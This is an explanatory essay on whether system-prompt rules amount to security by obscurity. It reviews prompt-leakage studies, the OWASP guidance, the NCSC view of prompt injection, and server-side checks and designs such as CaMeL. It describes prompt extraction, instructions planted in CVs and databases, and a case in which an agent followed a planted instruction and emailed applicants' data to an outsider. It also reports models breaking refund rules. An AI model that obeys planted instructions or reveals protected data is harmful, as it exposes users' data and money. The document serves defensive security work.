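There is better evidence about announcing flaws than about publishing code. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws announced publicly with attacks on flaws first disclosed to a limited group. Public announcement made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. This supports the early warning that Bellovin and Bush recommended, but it does not show whether the software would have been safer if its code had been secret.

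Rescorla cites an earlier study in which the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. At that rate, half of the attacks in the first 400 days would happen in the first 100. Quick repairs would therefore prevent many attacks, but customers who waited a year would still be at risk.

As a fairer test, Anderson suggested following a program that has split into an open version and a closed one. Because the two versions would start with the same code and flaws, later differences would be easier to attribute to openness. Even then, the two versions might attract different developers.

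A split would also show what happens when a project closes code that used to be open. Attackers can keep the old copies, so closing the project hides only later changes. That may still be useful. Anderson notes that most bugs are in recently added code and that the source makes it easier to see which parts are new. The protection would be greatest for a service that runs only on its owner's servers, since attackers could not take the new program apart. But outside researchers would also lose access to the new code, and the owner would have to find enough bugs to make up for losing their help.

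## Are instructions in a system prompt security by obscurity?

Suppose an online shop's assistant runs on a language model, and its system prompt contains the rule "Never disclose another customer's order." Customers cannot see the rule. If they could get around it after reading it, but not before, it is security by obscurity. Many such rules fail even when nobody has read them, because an instruction influences a language model's output but does not guarantee that the model will comply.

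### How an instruction reaches the model

Before each reply, the application joins the developer's system prompt, the conversation so far and any records or documents it has looked up. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with labels marking which text came from the developer and which from the user. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are only conventions. A model can learn in training to give the developer's text priority, but nothing in its design separates that text from the user's.

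The model then estimates how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it:

P(next token | system prompt, conversation, documents, reply so far)

The application picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. The shop's rule changes the probabilities so that a refusal is more likely when someone asks about a stranger's order. But the customer's message is in the same sequence and also changes the probabilities.

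The shop needs the rule only because its server gives the model any order it requests, and no program checks who placed the order before the reply goes out. If the server made that check, it would refuse every request for another customer's order, however the request was worded.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked inside models to see how an instruction loses its influence. As a model produces each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights:

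weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The formula also exaggerates small differences. Two tokens with equal scores get equal weights, but if one score rises by 2, that token gets about 88% of their combined weight.

When attackers extracted a prompt, Yang and colleagues found that attention weight had moved from the developer's protective instruction to the attacker's message early in the reply. They call this attention drift. Attention weights are only part of how a model produces its output, so the drift may not fully explain the failures. But a defence the researchers designed to reverse the drift reduced leaks, which suggests the drift is at least part of the cause.

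### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection occurs when a language model, against the developer's wishes, treats text from a user or a document as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites that use the database language SQL. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so if the visitor types SQL, the database may run it.

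Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as data, whatever it contains. This fix passes the disclosure test because a visitor who has read the whole command still cannot change it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer their instructions, or mark which text is data, but David C says this imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He thinks there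 is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

His example is a system that scores job applicants' CVs. A candidate can put an instruction to the model in their CV, and the model may follow it. The candidate can do this without having access to the system or seeing its prompt, so keeping the prompt secret would not prevent the attack.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The shop's assistant can read every order, but each customer is entitled to read only their own. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage a confused model can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

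This argument is based on how current models work, and a future design might separate instructions from data. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### What does OWASP say about secret prompts?

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. The seventh entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

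The first half of the advice is about disclosure and the second is about enforcement, which OWASP considers more important. If a leaked prompt describes users' roles and permissions, the leak may help an attacker, but the underlying fault is that the application relies on the model to check permissions. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and observing its replies, without seeing the exact wording.

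One of OWASP's examples fits this reasoning poorly. A bank's chatbot has a system prompt that states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. According to OWASP, attackers who learn these limits can bypass them, but hiding the limits makes little difference. If the bank's servers refuse larger transactions, knowing the limits doesn't help an attacker exceed them. If only the model applies the limits, a customer who has never heard of them might ask for $6,000 and get it.

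OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that the entry is now LLM08:2026, "Hidden Context Exposure". It covers everything the model receives that users are not supposed to see, including policy documents that the application looks up and descriptions of the tools the model can use. OWASP still tells developers to assume that attackers can discover this material and that its contents "should not be considered a secret". It says that exposure makes other weaknesses worse and ranges in severity from informational to critical.

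The advice about enforcement also remains, according to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag. The guide cites CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) as the matching entry in MITRE's catalogue, rather than CWE-656 (reliance on obscurity).

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 top ten list, as it was in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that it would not have made the list if OWASP had used only its records of real incidents. OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Another possible reason is that companies do not always count a model's failure to follow instructions as a product flaw. Yang and colleagues quote a policy in which OpenAI says model safety problems are not "individual,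 discrete bugs" that it can fix directly. The low count is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is rare.

### How secret are system prompts in practice?

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and services run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In total, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms.

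Where possible, the researchers asked developers to confirm the leaks. Otherwise, they counted a leak if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten repeated attempts and two researchers agreed it was genuine. Some prompts counted this way could be inventions that the model produced consistently, but these are unlikely to account for most of the total.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had an instruction not to disclose them. Yang and colleagues conclude that these instructions offer limited protection. They do not report how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one, so the 52% figure does not show how much the instructions helped. But even if all 136 had one, about 80% of the applications with such an instruction would still have leaked.

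Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, and 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. One travel-planning application's prompt contained the key to its developer's account with a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. Of 363 models in an online catalogue, 17 were unsuitable or unavailable for testing. Of the other 346, 296 (86%) revealed the code and 50 did not.

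A model counted as having leaked the code if it did so even once, so this figure does not show how often an attempt succeeds. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might protect a credit card number better. The 50 models that resisted might have revealed the code to a different attacker. The experiment mainly shows poor enforcement, because the attacker began without the code and models revealed it despite the rule.

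Attackers often do not need to extract a system prompt themselves. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe public collections of prompts from the programming tools Cursor, Devin and Replit and more than 30 other AI products. More than 137,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have bookmarked these collections.

An application can also expose its system prompt through a programming mistake. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes such a mistake in a program that lets an organisation offer several models to its staff. When an ordinary user logged in, the server sent the user's browser the system prompts that administrators had written, and the user could read them in the server's response.

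Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing the main system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI began publishing those of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Such published prompts mostly cover matters such as tone, formatting and sensitive subjects, so their publication does not show that a shop could safely publish a rule that is the only protection for its customers' orders.

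### How prompts compare with the five software controls

Each of the five software controls described earlier has a rough equivalent in a system prompt.

| Software control | Similar use of a system prompt | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden form field | The prompt states a customer's discount, and the server charges whatever price the model sends | The customer cannot edit the prompt, and has to get the model to send a different price |
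| Check that runs only in the browser | The prompt tells the model to ask for a surname before opening an order | The customer cannot delete the check, but the model may skip it by mistake |
| Password or key built into a program | The prompt contains the password to a database | The comparison is close, but the developer can usually replace the password in one place |
| Unlisted or guessable web address | The prompt tells the model not to mention a refund tool that has no other protection | An address works for anyone who has it, while the model may refuse someone who knows about the tool |
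| Block list | The prompt lists subjects that the model must not discuss | The model may recognise a forbidden subject in new words, but may also answer a request that it refused earlier |

The system prompt normally stays on the developer's server, so a user who extracts it gets a copy but cannot change the original. That makes it safer than a price in a web form, which the user can edit. But they often share a more serious fault, the missing check on the server.

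The other main difference is that a model's behaviour is partly random. A customer who edits a hidden price pays the lower price every time, whereas a customer who asks the assistant for a stranger's order may fail 49 times and succeed on the fiftieth. An instruction can also have an advantage over a block list. David C warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A model that follows an instruction does not need an exact match, so it can refuse many requests the developer never thought of.

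### Testing a rule before and after publication

For a prompt-based control, the disclosure test gives a rate rather than a yes or no. A developer can measure it by giving two equally skilled groups of testers the same number of tries. One group does not see the prompt, and the other sees all of it, including any passwords.

The rates in this table are invented to show how to interpret the results.

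| Attempts that break the rule before publication | Attempts that break it after publication | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | The rule relied on obscurity |
| 40% | 42% | The rule was weak anyway |
| 0% | 0% | Something else probably enforces the rule |

If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 40% when the prompt is published, most of the protection came from hiding the prompt. Hiding it still only delayed attackers, because even at 2% an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 35 independent tries. At 40%, reaching an even chance takes only two. A published prompt can help attackers this much partly because anyone with access to the same model can set up a private copy of the application and practise on it, where the developer cannot limit or notice their tries.

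If the rule's failure rate rises only from 40% to 42% after publication, publishing the prompt did little harm, so hiding it again would help little. The difference may also be due to chance, which could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points with 100 attempts in each group. The developer would need thousands of attempts to measure a small effect, but does not need them to see that a rule that fails 40% of the time is inadequate.

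A rate of zero in both groups suggests that something outside the prompt stops the attack, such as a server that refuses to release other customers' orders. It does not prove this, because a rule that fails 3% of the time would show no failures in 100 attempts about one time in 20. The developer should check the server's code as well as the test results.

#### A measured example

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extracted prompt helps an attacker take over a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot printed a harmless sentence the researchers had chosen. Attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and up to 76.67% with one.

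These figures look like the first row of the table, but some of the increase may come from the text of the attack, which the researchers also changed when they added the extracted prompt. One extraction method recovered, on average, less than 1% of the original prompts' key terms, yet attacks using its results succeeded 40.67% of the time. Knowing the key terms can hardly explain that increase. The best extraction method recovered about 31% of the terms, and success rose by another 36 percentage points, so a more accurate copy probably did help. A fairer test would use the same attack text with an accurate prompt and with an unrelated one of the same length.

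The test also did not include a rule that protected anything. It shows that knowing a prompt can help an attacker redirect a model, but not how much more often the shop's assistant would disclose a stranger's order if the attacker knew its prompt.

Attackers may gain less from knowing how a defence works than from being able to learn from several tries. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), attackers who knew how a defence for medical AI systems worked succeeded in 3–14% of cases, while attackers who adapted over several tries succeeded in 27–35%.

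### Which prompt-based controls does the label fit?

Some prompt-based controls clearly fit MITRE's definition, because reading the prompt is enough to defeat them. Anyone who reads a database password in a prompt can use it if they can reach the database. In a less obvious example from SecureFlag, the prompt tells the model to send customers with a certain membership code to a premium service. A customer who learns the code can claim to be a premium member. The code is the same for every premium member, so it is part of the mechanism rather than a key.

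The shop's rule about other customers' orders is different. An attacker can try to get the model to break the rule without having read it, and reading it is not enough to succeed. The rule is also easy to guess, since nobody would expect a shop to permit such disclosures. The attacker has to find a message that works, and nobody can calculate how long that will take. Finding one is more like finding an undiscovered flaw in a public program than finding a hidden key or hiding place.

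The fault is that the shop does not check whether the customer is entitled to see the order, so calling this rule security by obscurity is inaccurate. MITRE has a more specific entry for this fault, "Missing Authorization" (CWE-862). The term is also inaccurate for a website that is open to SQL injection. An attacker may find that flaw sooner after reading the website's code, but the fault is the way the website builds its commands, not a reliance on secrecy.

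The label affects what developers do next. A developer who thinks the problem is a leaked prompt may add an instruction not to disclose it, as about half the developers of the leaking applications had done. Another may publish the prompt and assume that this solves the problem. Neither step makes the shop's server refuse a request for someone else's order.

Some rules fall in between. A rule that users break 20% of the time before publication and 40% afterwards is weak, but secrecy gives it some protection. Such a rule may change category when the developer switches models, because the same sentence can influence two models differently. The developer would have to repeat the test after each switch.

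### What prompt-based controls are good for

Most customers who ask the shop's assistant about an order that isn't theirs are not attackers. They may have mistyped an order number or be asking about a gift from a relative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this happens 1,000 times a month and that the assistant would disclose the order every time if it had no rule. A rule that works 98% of the time would prevent 980 of these disclosures. The rule takes a minute to write and requires no change to the shop's server.

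A simple rule can also discourage attackers who don't try very hard. Li and colleagues added a plain instruction against disclosure to their chatbot's prompt and repeated their extraction tests. The strongest method's recovery of key terms fell from about 50% to 15%, and a simple direct method's fell from 13% to 3%. Two of the six methods did slightly better with the instruction than without it. The researchers had not designed any of the six to get past a defence, so the test does not show how the instruction would perform against a determined attacker.

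Casual users sometimes succeed too. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recall a Chevrolet dealership whose chatbot agreed in 2023 to sell a customer a new SUV for one dollar. The company that supplied the chatbot took it offline.

A prompt may be the most practical place for some rules, such as a shop's requirements that its assistant be polite, avoid giving legal advice and keep its answers short. A server can easily check whether two customer numbers match, but not so easily whether a paragraph amounts to legal advice. OWASP partly accepts this, since it tells developers to avoid controlling behaviour through prompts "where possible". An occasional rude or overlong answer is usually tolerable, and the shop can correct it afterwards.

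Disclosing a customer's address is harder to undo. If the shop's rule fails 2% of the time, the 20 disclosures that still happen each month may all be honest mistakes. But an attacker who sends 1,000 requests for strangers' orders would also get about 20 addresses, and could send another 1,000 requests the next day.

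## How can a rule be enforced without keeping it secret?

If a shop cannot accept a rule that fails 2% of the time, it must put the rule where the model's output cannot override it. Suppose the shop's assistant may refund up to $500 on an order, and staff must approve anything larger. The shop can build this limit in two ways.

In version one, the limit is a sentence in the system prompt: "Never refund more than $500 on an order." To make a refund, the model sends an order number and an amount to the shop's payment service, which pays whatever amount the model requests.

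In version two, the payment service applies the limit itself. It takes the customer's identity from the login, checks that the order belongs to that customer and adds up any earlier refunds on it. It then pays no more than $500 in total, whatever the model outputs.

### The same request in both versions

A customer buys a $900 camera, which works perfectly. She tells the assistant that it arrived broken and that a manager has already approved a full refund.

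In version one, the prompt is secret, so she does not know there is a limit. The model will probably follow the rule and decline. If it does not, it sends the order number and the amount to the payment service, which pays her $900.

If the shop publishes the prompt, she knows the exact wording of the limit. She can invent a story to fit it, such as a claim that the limit applies to each part of the camera separately, or practise on a private copy of the assistant until a message works. The model will probably break the limit more often, and the shop loses $900 each time.

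In version two, her story may lead the model to send the same request. The payment service confirms that the order is hers but rejects the refund because 900 is over the limit of 500. It returns the reason, so the model can tell her that a member of staff has to approve the refund. Publishing the prompt makes no difference, because the payment service receives only an order number and an amount. To claim on someone else's order, she would still need that person's login, which depends on a key. Version two therefore passes the disclosure test, and the shop could print the limit on its website.

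A public rule has to be complete. If the payment service looked at each request separately, a customer who knew the limit could get around it by asking for $450 twice. The service also cannot tell whether the camera is broken, so she may still talk the model into a $500 refund that she does not deserve. The check only limits how much the shop can lose on each order.

### Do outside checks work with real models?

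*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from a customer-service benchmark. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card returned an order and insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt said that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, still tried to send the money to PayPal.

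The researchers then added Agent-C, a program that checks each action against formal rules before the action runs. With it, the model refused the PayPal refund and passed the customer to a human. In tests on retail and airline tasks, the share of cases that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The models also completed slightly more tasks correctly. The 100% measures compliance only with the rules written in Agent-C's formal language, not with any rule that someone left out or translated wrongly.

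A system can refuse a request, explain why, and still complete a version that the rules allow. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid with a gift card wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. A check outside the model blocked the request and returned the reason, and the model explained the policy to the customer. The customer called it ridiculous but agreed to a refund to the gift card, which then went through.

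Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, with three models and 164 airline and retail tasks. The prompt contained the rules in every run, and in half of the runs a monitor outside the model also enforced them. With the monitor, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though one of the three models did slightly worse. The checks typically took less than a millisecond, so speed is not a reason to rely on the prompt alone.

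### Six steps for moving a rule out of the prompt

The changes between the two versions of the refund assistant apply to most rules about what a model may do:

1. Move the check to a component that the attacker cannot alter. The payment service runs on the shop's server and accepts only requests in a fixed form. It also needs a reliable way to identify the customer, because a name typed into the chat proves nothing.
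2. Permit only listed actions. The assistant can look up an order, request a refund or call a member of staff. The server refuses everything else.
3. Give the model the least access it needs. It should be able to read the current customer's orders, but not everyone's. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks.
4. Keep credentials out of the model's text. The server program that contacts the payment service holds the password for it. The model cannot reveal a password that it has never received.
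5. Make secrets replaceable, with a separate password for each service.
6. Log every attempt, including the refused ones, in a place where the model cannot edit the record.

For refunds above $500, the shop can add what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, which requires two keys instead of one. The model prepares the refund and a staff member approves it, so deceiving the model is not enough to get the refund.

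### Design patterns for agents that read strangers' text

A limit on refunds is easy to check because it applies to a single action. An assistant that reads emails or web pages is harder to protect, because a stranger's text can lead it to do something its user is allowed to do. A manager may be allowed to email customer records to a colleague, but the assistant should not send them just because a complaint in the inbox contained an instruction to do so.

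*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
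| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
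| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

None of these patterns depends on secrecy. An attacker who knows that an assistant can take only three actions still can't make it take any others.

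One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop. A customer might try to make it return another customer's order. As in version two of the refund assistant, the remedy is to require the customer's login or block access to other people's data for the whole session. They consider it harder to keep the chatbot on the subject of furniture. A filter that checks whether each message is on topic can fail if a customer combines a question about sofas with an unrelated one.

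They support the patterns by reasoning about these cases rather than with measurements. They accept that the patterns make agents less flexible, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It has two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time. Suppose a manager asks it to summarise today's complaints and send the summary to a colleague, Julie.

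The privileged model sees the manager's request but none of the complaints. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
complaints = read_inbox("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", complaints)
send_email("Julie", summary)
```

The interpreter then runs the program. At the second line, it gives the complaints to the quarantined model, which can read text and return an answer but cannot use any tools. If a complaint contains the instruction "refund order 1182", the instruction might still spoil the summary, but it cannot cause a refund because nothing in the program can make one.

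The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, it can apply a security policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to people without permission to read it. This protects against an attacker who cannot add an action but can change what an existing action sends.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, which works for the manager but not for the customer with the $900 camera. Her message is the request, so the privileged model would read her story and might write a program that refunds $900. The shop would still need a refund limit in its payment service or in CaMeL's security policies.

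### What does the protection cost?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security result but differ widely on the size of CaMeL's drawbacks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models as teams of agents, with CaMeL protecting each agent. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models seem to cope better with having to write the whole program in advance.

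These tests left out the security policies, which can reduce task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the policies were off, but only 37.5% with both when they were on. Both conditions included the two models and the interpreter, so the policies alone account for the drop. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the planned program did not contain the actions the attack needed, so those attacks would normally fail without any policy.

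Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the most severe result in *AgentDyn*. They designed 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan as it learns more, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without protection. With CaMeL, GPT-4o and the other three models completed none. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agents completed no tasks. By the researchers' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how common such tasks are in a particular job.

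*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than lightweight defences such as filters, partly because the model has to write long programs.

### Gaps that later work found

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but pasted a summary of them into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

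The researchers fixed this by giving each request between agents separate fields for instructions and data, and making the interpreter keep them apart. No attack then succeeded in 4,745 attacked runs. The fix reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. If a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only when the customer's bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL did not mark the variable as secret in that case because the program had not changed it. The researchers wrote their own interpreter, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks such flows correctly. An agent built on it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

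In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. No analysis of where data came from can solve this, because the user had told the agent to follow the file's instructions.

Other work has tested the design in new settings:

- CaMeL checks each action separately, a limit that *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as "temporally local" and tries to overcome with rules about sequences of actions. The same gap would let a customer collect two refunds of $450.
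- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that click on a screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models. An attacker could still send the agent to a malicious site by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, because the plan already included a step for closing such notices.
- *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified control based on CaMeL hardly reduced attacks on agents that type commands to an operating system. It was not the full system, so the result mainly shows that copying one part of the design may not be enough.

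### Rules that no permission check can decide

A payment service can compare two numbers, but it cannot judge whether a reply is honest, kind or harmful. For example, one of the eight rules for a refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) requires the agent to refund exactly the authorised amount, which a line of code can check. Another requires its final reply to assert only what the evidence supports, and someone or something has to read the reply to judge that.

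Palumbo and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested their monitor on AgentDojo. With their preferred policy, only 0.2% of attacks had any effect, and those worked through the agent's final text, which the monitor did not check.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting what the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and must not contradict the official leaflet. The chatbot could find the relevant passages and display them word for word instead of composing an answer. Every sentence would then come from the leaflet, but a user could still manipulate the search so that it left out a warning.

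Code can check parts of many rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) splits a customer-service policy in two. Code works out facts from the records, such as how many hours ago a customer made a booking, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest. *PolicyGuard* (2026) explains that code alone may not be enough because automatically written checks without access to the conversation cannot determine whether the agent followed the right procedure with the customer. A model that reads the conversation can judge this, but it can make mistakes.

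### Labelling and monitoring imperfect controls

Saltzer and Schroeder separated protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and warned against claiming that such features provide security. The same distinction applies to prompts. A shop could list where it enforces each rule and what it can expect from that enforcement.

| Rule | Where the shop enforces it | Label | What staff monitor |
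|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $500 on an order | Payment service | Enforced | Refused requests, and tests of the service itself |
| Show customers only their own orders | Order database | Enforced | Refused requests |
| Do not invent delivery dates | Prompt, plus a second model that reads replies | Best effort | A random sample of replies |
| Be polite | Prompt | Best effort | Complaints and a random sample |

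The label shows colleagues which rules they can rely on safely. A developer who sees "best effort" beside a rule should not give the assistant a new power that would be dangerous if the rule failed.

An independent check of the output, which OWASP prefers to instructions in the prompt, can reduce the failures that reach customers. If the model breaks a rule in 2% of replies and a second model misses 10% of those, 0.2% of all replies break the rule and reach customers. This assumes the two models fail independently. A message that makes the first model break the rule may well make the second miss the violation, so the shop should measure the combined failure rate instead of multiplying the two rates.

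If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%. This estimate applies to ordinary customers, not to someone looking for a message that gets around the rule, so the shop also needs testers who have read the prompt.

The payment service's log can also be used, at no extra cost, to measure how often the model breaks the rule. If the prompt in version two also states the limit, the model has broken the rule each time a request above $500 reaches the service. The service refuses these requests, so the shop loses no money. A sudden rise in them may mean that a new model follows the prompt less reliably, and many refusals on one account suggest an attack. Holding refunds for a day before paying them would give staff time to act on such a warning.

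Human approval is useful for the few decisions that no program can make, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If a best-effort rule still fails too often, the shop can stop using the model for that task. For example, the website can copy the delivery date from the order record and display it beside the chat, so the model never has to write one.
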